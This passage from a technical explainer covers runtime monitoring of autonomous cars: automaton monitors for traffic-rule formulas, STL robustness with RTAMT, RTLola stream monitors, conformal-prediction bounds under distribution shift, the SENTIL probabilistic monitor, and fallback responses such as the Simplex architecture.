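Car A meets its obligation at the last possible sample, and car B violates the rule at the same moment. One counter is enough even if the trigger holds at every sample, because the oldest obligation expires first and a single sample at which the car is slow meets all of them. The automaton has five states, one for each counter value from 0 to 3 and one for "violated". With ten samples a second, it would have 32 states, which fit into five bits of memory.

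A small change to the rule can make the automaton much larger. Suppose the speed had to be below 0.5 m/s *exactly* 3 seconds after each trigger. A slow sample would then satisfy the rule for only one trigger, so the monitor would have to store which of the last 30 samples contained a trigger. This requires 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. A table of that size is impractical, but the same information fits in 30 bits, so practical tools often store counters and recent values instead of an explicit automaton.

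The repaired red-light formula has no deadline, and its monitor needs only three states. The monitor stores whether, at the previous sample, the light was red, the car had not reached the line, and it had no permission to turn. If all three were true and the front bumper is now at or past the line, the monitor reports a violation.

### Rules that a finite trace cannot settle

After car A slows down, its obligation is over, but the verdict on the whole rule is still "undecided" because the rule begins with "always" and the car may violate it at the next red light. The same is true of any "always" rule. One sample at 90 km/h or more refutes "the car always stays below 90 km/h", but no amount of slower driving confirms it. In the logs of a finished trip, "undecided" therefore means that the monitor found no violation on that trip.

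A monitor can neither refute nor confirm a rule that something happens infinitely often, such as "the car sends a status message infinitely often". Whatever the car has done so far, it could go on sending messages forever or never send another. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* if no continuation, however long, leads to a verdict of true or false, and a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces. Every trace is ugly for an "infinitely often" rule, even the empty one, so the construction produces a monitor with a single state labelled "undecided".

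Such formulas are common in practice. Of the 97 usable formulas in the collection, 43 produced a one-state monitor. An engineer who gets one learns before the car is on the road that the rule needs a time limit, such as "at least one message every 2 seconds".

Even for a monitorable formula, a long run without an alarm may be little evidence that the system satisfies it. One of Bauer and colleagues' examples, translated into driving, is the rule "either the car stays in the left or right lane until it reaches its exit, or it stays in the right lane forever". The monitor returns "undecided" forever both for a car that stays in the right lane forever, which satisfies the rule, and for one that stays in the left lane forever, which violates it.

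The construction always gives its verdict at the earliest possible observation, however the engineer phrased the formula. Some other methods, which work through the formula piece by piece, do not. For example, □p and □(p ∨ ◇false) mean the same thing, since "false" never becomes true. When p fails, a piecewise method reports a violation of the first formula but never reaches a verdict on the second, because it keeps waiting for ◇false to be resolved.

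### Measuring the margin

STL's robustness value shows how narrowly a trace passed or failed. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a library of the same name that generates robustness monitors from STL formulas. The definition is recursive, so the value of a formula comes from the values of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
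| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ in the time window |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ in the time window |

"Until" combines these. Each moment in the window has a score, which is the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value before it. The robustness of "φ until ψ" is the largest of these scores.

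Suppose the limit is 90 km/h and a car records speeds of 70, 82, 85 and 78 km/h. The margins are 20, 8, 5 and 12 km/h, and the robustness of "always below 90" is the smallest of these, 5 km/h. A single sample at 93 km/h would have made it −3 km/h. For the deadline in the previous example, "eventually" takes the largest margin. Car A's margins are −4.5, −3.5, −1.5 and 0.2 m/s, so its robustness is 0.2 m/s, while car B's is −0.5 m/s.

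Car A would have scored the same 0.2 if it had slowed to 0.3 m/s after one second, because this kind of robustness does not depend on how close the car came to the deadline. Time robustness measures how far the trace could shift in time before the verdict changed.

Robustness values are hard to compare when they are in different units. Suppose a rule requires a speed below 90 km/h and a gap of more than 30 metres, and the car drives at 85 km/h with a gap of 33 metres. The margins are 5 and 3, so the robustness is 3, the smaller of the two, and the gap rule appears closer to being broken. If the engineers record speed in metres per second instead, the speed margin becomes 1.4 and the speed rule appears closer. The verdict is the same in both cases because it depends only on the sign, but the size of the robustness value depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Engineers can divide each margin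 by a reference value, but they have to choose that value. Dividing by the limit itself, for example, assumes that 10% of the speed limit matters as much as 10% of the required gap.

The robustness value can also depend on things outside the car's control. Take the rule "if a pedestrian is within 10 metres, the car's speed is below 2 m/s", and suppose a pedestrian is 9 metres away while the car drives at 5 m/s. An "if–then" formula means "not the first part, or the second part", so its robustness is the larger of −1 (for the distance) and −3 (for the speed), which is −1. The violation looks small because the pedestrian was only a metre inside the limit. RTAMT supports a variant called interface-aware STL, in which engineers mark variables as inputs or outputs. This variant can hold the pedestrian's position fixed and measure only the car's speed, which gives −3. If the pedestrian had been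 11 metres away, ordinary robustness would have been at least 1, while the variant would have given infinity because the rule doesn't limit the car's speed at that distance.

### Computing robustness while the car drives

When the trigger occurs, a monitor for "slow within 3 seconds" does not yet have the samples it needs. RTAMT therefore rewrites the formula to refer only to the past. It first calculates the formula's horizon, which is how far into the future the formula extends. For a limit of 5 seconds nested inside a limit of 10 seconds, the horizon is 15 seconds. The monitor then delays its evaluation by the length of the horizon. The 3-second rule becomes "if the trigger held 3 seconds ago, the car was slow at some moment in the last 3 seconds".

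Each robustness value therefore arrives 3 seconds late. For this rule, the delay only affects reports that the rule was satisfied, since a violation isn't certain until the third second. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention another approach, by Deshmukh and colleagues, which reports at every step the lowest and highest values that the robustness could still take. After 2 seconds, car A's best margin so far is −1.5. Speed can't fall below zero, so the margin can't exceed 0.5 and the final value must lie between −1.5 and 0.5. The verdict is undecided as long as the range includes both positive and negative values.

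Sun and colleagues' REDriver checks the planned path, so it doesn't have to wait for the drive to finish. The plan lacks some variables, such as whether the fog lights will be on, because the car sets them later. REDriver tries each possible value and counts the plan as lawful if at least one satisfies the formula.

A monitor evaluates "always" and "eventually" with time limits by finding the minimum or maximum in a window that slides forward with each sample. A simple program searches the whole window every time, but it is faster to discard samples that can no longer be the minimum or maximum. In the speed-limit example, once the margin of 5 arrives, the earlier 20 and 8 can no longer be the minimum, so the faster program drops them. It keeps the 12 that follows, which may become the minimum when the 5 leaves the window.

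Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), in *RTAMT*, measured how long a single update takes on a laptop for an "always" formula with windows of different lengths:

| Samples in the window | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 ms | 0.23 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.8 ms | 29 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 46 ms | 72 s |

At ten samples a second, a 3-second limit covers about 30 samples, so either version is easily fast enough for a traffic rule. A window of a million samples would last nearly 28 hours.

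These figures are for monitors that read samples at a fixed rate, which limits how many samples they have to store. But these monitors miss anything that happens between samples. A car that records its speed once a second could drop below 0.5 m/s and speed up again without the monitor detecting it. RTAMT can also generate monitors that accept samples at irregular times, but the memory they need has no upper limit, since any number of samples could arrive within 3 seconds.

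### Stream languages and the choice of tool

Some useful checks are awkward or impossible to write in temporal logic. STL, for example, has no operator for counting or averaging. Stream languages such as RTLola can express these checks. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025), by RTLola's developers Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, explains how the language works. An engineer writes equations that compute new streams of values from sensor data. Like spreadsheet formulas, they recalculate whenever new data arrive. Some of the equations define alarm conditions. The tutorial's example warns a drone when another aircraft is close and still approaching. RTLola has run on research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center and on electric aircraft from Volocopter. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) also lists uses in cars and in checking the fairness of algorithms.

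*FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that would also suit a car. Once a second, the monitor counts the GPS readings from the last 2 seconds and raises an alarm if there are fewer than ten. This detects a failing sensor that would otherwise leave other monitors short of data.

RTLola calculates how much memory a monitor will need before the monitor runs. The compiler builds a graph showing which streams use values from which others, and how far back those values go. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the basic calculation, which multiplies the number of a stream's past values that other streams use by the size of one value. The compiler rejects equations that depend on each other's current values, because neither can be computed first.

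The number of readings in a sliding window isn't known in advance, so RTLola divides the window into equal buckets and stores only a summary of each. To compute a car's average speed over the last 3 seconds, once a second, it keeps three one-second buckets, each with a sum and a count. If one bucket has two readings that add up to 20.1 m/s, another has a single reading of 9.9 m/s and the third is empty, the average is 30 divided by 3, or 10 m/s. This method works for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums, but not for an exact median, which requires the individual readings.

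An RTLola monitor needs a fixed amount of memory, so it can run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The circuits evaluate independent equations at the same time and need no operating system. In tests on flight and network data, the monitors ran on small boards and used less than 2 watts. Other researchers have put STL and MTL monitors on FPGAs.

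Stream languages are more powerful, but Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants a temporal operator has to write out its meaning as equations. For the deadline rule, that means writing the counter by hand, and a mistake such as starting at 4 instead of 3 would change the rule without any warning.

| | Automata | RTAMT | RTLola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | LTL formula | STL formula | Equations |
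| Output | True, false or undecided | Robustness | Any computed value, plus alarms |
| Work per observation | One change of state | Grows with the window | Fixed by the equations |
| Memory | Can be doubly exponential in the formula | Limited only at a fixed sampling rate | Known in advance |
| Runs on | Almost any processor | Python or C++, with links to robot software and Simulink | Interpreter, compiled code or FPGA |

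An automaton is the simplest choice for a plain prohibition such as the repaired red-light rule. RTAMT suits rules about measured quantities where near misses matter, and RTLola suits checks on sensors and statistics, so a car could use all three.

Several monitors together can also help locate a fault. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran four STL formulas on a simulated household robot. One required the whole robot to keep its distance from obstacles, and the others covered perception, planning and control. When they deliberately broke the planner, the robot hit a desk. The planner's robustness fell below zero before that of the whole robot, while perception and control stayed positive, which pointed to the planner as the cause. However, the perception monitor compared the robot's detections with true positions from the simulator, which a robot in a real house does not have.

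### Checking the generated code

Bauer and colleagues prove that their automaton returns the correct verdict for every finite trace. The proof covers only the mathematical construction, so a bug in the generator could still produce a faulty monitor.

Engineers can check a small automaton by hand. The deadline monitor has five states and four possible inputs, since each sample either contains the trigger or not and is either slow or not. It therefore has 20 transitions to check. For larger automata, engineers can build the monitor with two independently written generators and use an algorithm to determine whether the two results give the same verdict on every trace.

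Another option is to prove the monitoring program correct. Basin, Traytel and colleagues wrote a monitor called VeriMon in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved that its verdicts match the definition of the logic, and exported the program. The proof covers every formula that VeriMon accepts. In 2020, Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues instead checked each generated monitor separately. Their compiler for Lola, the language on which RTLola is based, adds logical annotations to the Rust code it generates, and a separate proof tool uses them to check that code. An error in the compiler then makes the proof fail before the monitor is installed in the car.

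None of these methods covers the predicates. A verified monitor for the repaired red-light rule still gives wrong verdicts if the predicate code measures the distance to the line from the roof-mounted sensor instead of the front bumper.

### A traffic-light monitor from law to code

*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes the whole process of turning a legal text into a monitor that runs in a simulated car. Aniculaesei and Elhajji translated the formulas into code by hand, so their work also shows what can go wrong without a generator.

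The monitor covers the case where a light changes from green to amber as the car approaches. X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and X₀ is the longest distance from which it can still clear the junction before the light turns red. If X₀ is smaller than X_C, a car between the two distances is in the *dilemma zone*, too close to stop safely and too far away to get across in time.

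Suppose a car travels at 14 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes comfortably at 3.5 m/s². It needs 7 metres to react and 28 to brake, so X_C is 35 metres. If amber lasts 3 seconds, the car can travel 42 metres before it ends. If the car has to be 20 metres past the line to clear the junction, X₀ is 22 metres. The dilemma zone then extends from 22 to 35 metres before the line.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji started with the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most traffic-light rules in continental Europe, and derived three safety requirements. They rewrote each one as a complete active sentence with a single verb and the word "shall", which marks it as binding. Then they translated the sentences into LTL:

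| Situation | Required at the next step |
|---|---|
| The light is red or amber, and the distance equals X_C | Progressive braking |
| The light has just changed from green to amber, and the distance is between X₀ and X_C | Emergency braking |
| The light has just changed from green to amber, and the distance is at most X₀ | Keep driving |

The second rule makes sense only if X_C assumes comfortable braking. With emergency braking at 7 m/s², the car in the example stops in 21 metres, so it can stop before the line from anywhere in the dilemma zone. If X_C were the shortest stopping distance the brakes allow, a car that braked hard inside the zone would stop past the line.

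Taken literally, the first formula almost never applies, because it requires the distance to equal X_C exactly, and a moving car will usually skip that value between samples. The three formulas also require nothing of a car that first detects a red light when it is already closer than X_C. Replacing the equality in the first formula with an inequality would fix both problems.

Next, they wrote Python code for each predicate and built the monitor into the car's software. A neural network finds traffic lights in the camera image. The software projects distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) onto the image to work out how far away each light is. The monitor compares this distance with X_C and X₀, and a separate component switches the driving mode if necessary.

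In 100 simulated runs, the car approached a red light at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and never broke the traffic-light rules. The monitor's reaction time was 40 to 65 milliseconds, within the target of 100. A car moving at 13 m/s travels less than a metre in 65 milliseconds. The runs provide little evidence about the dilemma zone, which arises when a light turns amber, because they tested approaches to a red light. A human-operated control mode also replaced the autonomous driving system. In the run that Aniculaesei and Elhajji describe in detail, the monitor requested emergency braking at the red light well before the car reached the minimum stopping distance, although the only formula that covers red lights specifies progressive braking.

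A second experiment placed the car at 27 distances from a traffic light, with one run at each. The system found the relevant light every time up to 76 metres, and its distance measurements were accurate to within 0.4 metres. However, closer than 25 metres it also treated lights for other lanes as relevant, one or two of them at 20 to 25 metres and three or four below 10 metres. A green light for the next lane could then make the predicate "the light is green" true while the car's own light is red.

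## Predicting violations from uncertain observations

The monitor for the repaired red-light rule reports a violation only after the front bumper has crossed the line, which is too late to prevent it. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) makes the same point about runtime verification in general. It proposes a program that instead recommends the next action, as a navigation system does, and adjusts when the monitored system ignores its advice. For the car that needs 21 metres to stop from 14 m/s, a useful warning must come at least 1.5 seconds before it would cross the line.

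The observations may also be wrong. The predicate "the light is red" depends on how a neural network classifies a camera image, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* notes that subtle changes to an image can make a network misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Measured distances have errors too, and an error of a few tens of centimetres can make a car appear to be on the wrong side of the line.

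### Three ways to look ahead

The simplest method is to evaluate the formula on the car's planned trajectory and on one predicted path for each other road user. Sun and colleagues' REDriver checks the planned path this way. The method takes little computation, but its accuracy depends on the plan and the predictions. If the predictor predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, the monitor finds no conflict, even if the pedestrian was almost as likely to step out.

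Reachability analysis considers every state a vehicle could reach. Suppose another car is travelling at 14 m/s and can brake at up to 7 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After 2 seconds it could be anywhere from 14 to 34 metres ahead of where it started. If the monitored car stays clear of that whole stretch, the two cars cannot collide at that moment as long as the other car keeps within those limits. But after 3 seconds the stretch is more than 40 metres long, and in dense traffic the monitored car may have no room left to drive.

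*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions made by a language model. The model ranks pairs of actions, such as stopping while staying in lane. SANDRA translates each pair into a temporal-logic formula and adds formalised traffic rules. It then computes which states the car can reach while obeying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other traffic. If no such states remain at some point within the planning horizon, SANDRA rejects the pair and tries the next. If every pair fails, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

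Computing the exact set of states is generally infeasible, so Lin and colleagues compute a slightly larger set that encloses it. If the larger set is empty, no compliant trajectory exists. If it isn't empty, a planner still has to search for a compliant trajectory, because there may not be one. Lin and colleagues stress that the safety guarantee depends on how accurately the software predicts other traffic.

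The other option is to train a network to forecast the trajectory, measure its errors on recorded runs, and use them to bound the error of the next forecast.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory and predicted traffic | The rule holds if everyone moves as predicted | Little computation, but it can miss other likely futures |
| Reachable sets | Covers every movement within the assumed limits | Heavy computation, and false alarms in dense traffic |
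| Learned predictor with measured errors | The bound holds at a chosen rate, averaged over similar runs | Needs representative recordings, and promises nothing about a particular scene |

### Deriving a lower bound on robustness

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, obtain such a bound with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor and any distribution of errors. Their direct method has five steps:

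1. Train the predictor on some recorded runs, and keep k other runs for calibration.
2. Stop each calibration run at the same moment, predict the rest, and compute the robustness of the predicted and the actual trajectory.
3. Subtract the actual robustness from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Choose an error rate δ, sort the errors, and let C be the p-th smallest, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
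5. While the car drives, subtract C from each predicted robustness.

If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the p smallest is therefore p/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. Writing ρ for the actual robustness and ρ̂ for the predicted one, this gives

P(ρ̂ − ρ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

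Suppose a rule requires a gap of more than 10 m to the car ahead for the next 3 seconds. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% error rate, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the monitor uses the 95th smallest error. In this example, that error is 1.4 m. If the smallest predicted gap is 12 m, the predicted robustness is 2.0 m and the lower bound is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 m. The bound is positive, so the monitor gives the all-clear. If the smallest predicted gap is 11 m, the bound is −0.4 m and the monitor can't rule out a violation.

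A 5% error rate requires at least 19 calibration runs, and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999. With fewer runs, p is larger than k and the bound is infinite.

The direct method doesn't show which part of a formula is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error in the predicted state at each time step and finds the lowest robustness of any trajectory within those bounds. This shows which predicate might fail and when, but the method has to divide the error rate among the time steps. With 200 steps and a 5% rate, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs.

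They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the direct bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and neither method gave a false all-clear. They also tested the direct method on two neural-network controllers that steered a car through a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. In one of 100 test runs, one of the controllers broke a rule about staying near the centre of the lane despite an all-clear. Because the predictor forecasts states rather than verdicts, engineers can change the rule without retraining the predictor, but they have to recompute the calibration errors.

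### What the error rate means

The 5% error rate is an average over runs like those in the calibration set. If 90% of runs take place on dry roads and 10% in rain, a bound that holds in 99% of the dry runs but only 59% of the wet ones still holds in 95% of all runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) suggests dividing each error by an estimate of how hard the scene is to predict. The bound then widens in difficult scenes, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

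The guarantee also doesn't mean that 95% of all-clears are correct. If the monitor gives an all-clear in only 10% of runs, the bound could fail in half of those runs and still hold in 95% of runs overall, so half of the all-clears could be wrong.

The 5% also applies to one forecast at a fixed moment, not to a whole trip. A monitor that makes ten forecasts a second makes 36,000 an hour, and 5% of those is 1,800.

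The average is also taken over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. With 99 runs, the true rate for a particular set is typically within about two percentage points of 95%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for the calibration set the engineers actually have.

### When conditions change

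The ranking argument fails if the new runs come from a different source, for example if engineers calibrated the monitor in a simulator and the car now drives on real roads. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guaranteed rate then falls by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. A distance of 0.10 therefore lowers a 95% guarantee to 85%. The theorem concerns optimisation software, but the same argument applies to a driving monitor.

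Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on the shift and enlarges the bound to cover it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) expresses the new bound as the old one plus an allowance for the shift. In the example with 99 runs, a limit of 0.03 raises the target from 95% to 98%, so the monitor uses the 98th smallest error. If that error is 1.9 m, the lower bound on robustness falls from 0.6 to 0.1 m.

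Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* that the bound becomes infinite once the assumed shift reaches the error rate, so a monitor with a 5% error rate can't cover a shift of 0.05 or more.

Small changes can produce shifts of that size. Zhao and colleagues lowered the reference speed of a simulated drone swarm from 6 to 5.9 and estimated a shift of 0.172 in the prediction errors for one drone. In the 2023 study, a one-centimetre move in the area where a robot arm picked up a box produced a shift of about 0.05. Both studies used a 20% error rate, which leaves more room for shift but is far too high for a safety-critical rule.

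| Test | Ordinary bound | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|
| Running example in the 2023 study, direct method | Missed the 80% target | Reached it |
| Running example in the 2023 study, indirect methods | Reached it | Reached it |
| One drone in a swarm of five, direct method | Smaller, with no allowance for the shift | Held in more than 80% of runs on average |
| Rule that includes communication among five drones, direct method | Missed the 80% target | Larger, to allow for the shift |

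The indirect methods reached the target without a correction because their bounds were already very cautious. The robust versions also scale the errors at different times to a comparable size and use the largest from each run, rather than dividing the error rate among time steps as before.

A poor predictor makes the bounds loose. Zhao and colleagues compared three networks with a coverage target of 70%. The least accurate, a transformer, had the highest coverage, 87%, but only because its bounds were so loose that they gave little information about the true robustness. With five drones, the direct method took about 0.05 seconds per run, bounding the errors in the predicates took 0.09 seconds, and bounding every drone's position took 3.1 seconds, which is too long for a braking decision. These times exclude making the forecast.

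The robust method's main weakness is that it requires knowing how large the shift could be. Both studies estimated this from runs under the new conditions, but a manufacturer may not have such runs before release. A detector for unfamiliar inputs can warn that conditions have changed, but that alone doesn't establish the size of the shift.

Adaptive methods adjust the calibration data instead. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two. If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. For example, if rain makes up 10% of the calibration runs but 40% of current driving, each wet run gets a weight of 4 and each dry run a weight of two-thirds. This works only if the predictor is as accurate in each kind of weather as it was during calibration. If conditions drift gradually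 in an unknown way, the monitor can give more weight to recent errors.

The weights are usually estimates, which adds uncertainty. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for a range of possible weights. In their experiments, which included biomolecular design but not driving, the prediction bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data.

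The monitor itself can also cause a shift. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative lower bound on robustness triggers a safety override. If such an override makes a car brake earlier, the drivers behind it react differently, and the old calibration runs no longer represent its journeys. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses a similar problem, in which updated safety margins change the system's behaviour and can invalidate the original guarantee. It compares the errors under the old and new margins and adds an allowance for the difference.

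### SENTIL and rules about probability

Some rules state a probability themselves. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, describe a monitor for rules in probabilistic signal temporal logic, which adds a probability operator to STL. For example,

P≥0.99(□[0,10] (d ≥ d_min))

means that the car must have at least a 99% chance of keeping a safe distance for the next 10 seconds.

SENTIL fits a model of sensor noise to pairs of true values and sensor readings. When a new reading arrives, it uses the model to generate many possible signals and computes the robustness of each. It estimates the probability that the rule is satisfied as the share of signals with positive robustness, and gives a confidence interval for that estimate. The formula that Quansah and Bonnah use requires about 18,400 samples for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability. The interval covers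 only sampling error, so more samples will narrow it without correcting any error in the noise model.

SENTIL monitored the Apollo driving system during a simulated 15-minute drive in CARLA. At a congested intersection, the car was within 0.3 metres of its intended lateral position and its planned path was clear, so the deterministic check found no problem. But SENTIL calculated the probability of 10 seconds without a collision as 0.94, below the required 0.99, because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain. The car slowed down and left more room to the side, and the probability rose above 0.99 again within 1.8 seconds.

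This shows why uncertainty matters, but it is weak evidence against deterministic monitors in general. A check of lateral position isn't designed to detect pedestrians, and a deterministic monitor that tried several possible paths for each pedestrian might also have raised an alarm. The 0.94 depends on a model of how pedestrians move, which sensor calibration doesn't provide. A single event also can't show whether that number was accurate.

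SENTIL's median processing time was 0.64 milliseconds per frame, compared with 47 for a monitor based on RTAMT, the STL library from the previous section. Sensor data arrived 500 times a second, which left 2 milliseconds to process each frame. SENTIL met this limit in at least 99% of frames, but the average delay from measurement to detection was 2.1 milliseconds, including network transmission and data conversion.

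The comparison with RTAMT is only partly fair. SENTIL was faster even though it computes probabilities and RTAMT doesn't. But Yamaguchi and colleagues offer RTAMT in both Python and C++, and in the timings given earlier, the C++ version updated a window of 10,000 samples in less than a millisecond. A 10-second window at 500 samples a second has only 5,000 samples, so the C++ version might have met the deadline, at least for a single formula. Quansah and Bonnah timed the C++ version in a separate benchmark, but it processed samples one by one while the other tools evaluated a complete recording.

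*Reelay* (2026) reports that another robustness monitor, whose processing time does not grow with longer time limits, is much faster than RTAMT. Comparing SENTIL with Reelay and with RTAMT's C++ version, on the same formulas and in the same mode, would show much more clearly how fast SENTIL is.

Quansah and Bonnah also installed SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, in the trunk of an autonomous vehicle. It checked 60 formulas 85 times a second during a two-hour drive of 87 kilometres. Each cycle had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds, and the slowest took 11.09. At the average time per formula, there was room for only about four more formulas. RTAMT's 47 milliseconds is about 4 times the deadline, although they write that it exceeds the deadline "by a factor of 47".

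SENTIL flagged 23 violations on the drive, including three where the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell too low as traffic merged. Quansah and Bonnah don't compare these alarms with an independent record of what happened, so the drive shows that SENTIL can keep up on cheap hardware, but not how many alarms were false or how many violations it missed.

### When the answer is "unknown"

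The monitor should report "unknown" whenever its verdict depends on a missing or doubtful observation. "Unknown" differs from "undecided", where only the future is in doubt.

A missing observation doesn't always matter. Take the repaired red-light rule, with its exception for right turns, and suppose the monitor knows that no vehicle has priority:

| Light | Crossing the line | Turning right | Pedestrian with priority | Verdict at this moment |
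|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No | No | Unknown | No violation |
| Red | Yes | No | Unknown | Violation |
| Red | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Yes | No | No | Unknown |

The missing value does not affect the verdict in the first two rows, but it does in the last two.

Conformal prediction can show when a perception result is too doubtful to use. The classifier returns a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate. If the set contains only "red", the monitor treats the light as red, and if it contains both "red" and "green", the monitor treats the colour as unknown. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets, a method that uses a knowledge graph to keep the labels for a road user's type, location and action consistent with each other. On two driving datasets, the method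 made the sets up to 80% smaller without losing the coverage guarantee, and smaller sets leave fewer predicates unknown.

A monitor's forecast can also be "unknown". Zhao and colleagues note that a monitor can check the negated formula as well as the rule. It predicts that the rule will hold if the lower bound on the rule's robustness is positive, predicts a violation if the lower bound for the negation is positive, and otherwise returns "unknown". For example, if the error bound is 1.4 m in both directions, a predicted robustness of 2.0 m means "holds", −2.0 m means "violated" and 1.0 m means "unknown".

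The car still has to act when the monitor's answer is "unknown". Suppose trucks block its view of two of the 100 traffic lights it passes each day. If the monitor treats "unknown" as safe, it provides no check when perception has failed, and the car may drive through a red light without an alarm. Treating "unknown" as unsafe may make the car brake for a green light and surprise the driver behind. Frequent false alarms also give operators a reason to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

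Waiting for a better observation is riskier when the car is closer to the line. At 14 m/s, the car can slow down gently from 40 metres away while the camera takes more images, but from 21 metres it must brake hard immediately to stop before the line.

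## Choosing what happens when the monitor raises an alarm

A monitor's alarm can trigger anything from a log entry to an emergency stop. The table lists the main responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What happens | Safe when |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor stores the trace for engineers | Nothing has to change during this trip |
| Warn | A safety driver or remote operator gets an alert | That person has time to understand it and act |
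| Repair the plan | Software changes part of the planned trajectory | Observations and predictions are accurate, and the car can follow the new plan |
| Block an action | A shield replaces a command with an allowed one | At least one allowed command always remains |
| Hand over | A fallback controller drives | The fallback can still keep the car safe from its current state |
| Stop | The car brakes to a standstill | Traffic behind can stop too, and the car can safely stand where it ends up |

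Warnings need the most time because the safety driver has to react before the car brakes. If the driver takes 2 seconds to react at 14 m/s, the car travels 28 metres before braking and another 21 metres while stopping, so the warning has to come at least 49 metres before the line.

A stronger response can be less safe. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 m/s, with a truck 20 metres behind it at the same speed. If the truck driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the truck needs a gap of about 56 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the car. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 4 metres. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder option in the Apollo driving system, an emergency pull-over that slows the car to a set speed and stops it after a set distance. Where the vehicle stops also matters. *Feasibility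 Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) cites a March 2026 Axios report about a Waymo vehicle that blocked emergency medical services in Austin.

Braking can lead to a collision. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, replayed a recorded scene in which a car approaches a red light and another vehicle, coming from the side, stops to let it pass. The learned controller keeps slowing for the light. When the side vehicle moves off, the controller brakes harder and the two vehicles collide. With Guan and Li's corrections, the car speeds up briefly three times and passes the side vehicle with about half a metre to spare. In both versions the side vehicle follows its recorded path, but a real driver might have waited. The corrected car also accelerates towards a red light, so a monitor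 for traffic law might raise an alarm about the manoeuvre that avoids the crash.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues, is a standard way to organise a hand-over. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems ran. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, normally controls the system. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can analyse. A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

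Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, let the learned controller stay in charge only while the fallback controller can still recover the system. This requires a proof about the fallback, but none about the learned controller. The states from which a controller is certain to stabilise the system form its *region of attraction*. For a car, the fallback must also avoid breaking a safety rule while it stabilises the car. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the car leaves the region where both conditions hold. If it switches only after a violation, the fallback takes over in a state that the proof does not cover.

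A braking calculation shows where the switching point lies. Suppose the fallback's only task is to stop before a red light. It cuts the throttle at once, its brakes take τ = 0.5 seconds to act, and they then slow the car at b = 7 m/s². The monitor checks every T = 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learned controller might accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s². If the monitor doesn't switch now, the car could be going at v′ = v + aT by the next check. The monitor must therefore switch if the distance d to the line satisfies

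d ≤ vT + aT²/2 + v′τ + v′²/(2b)

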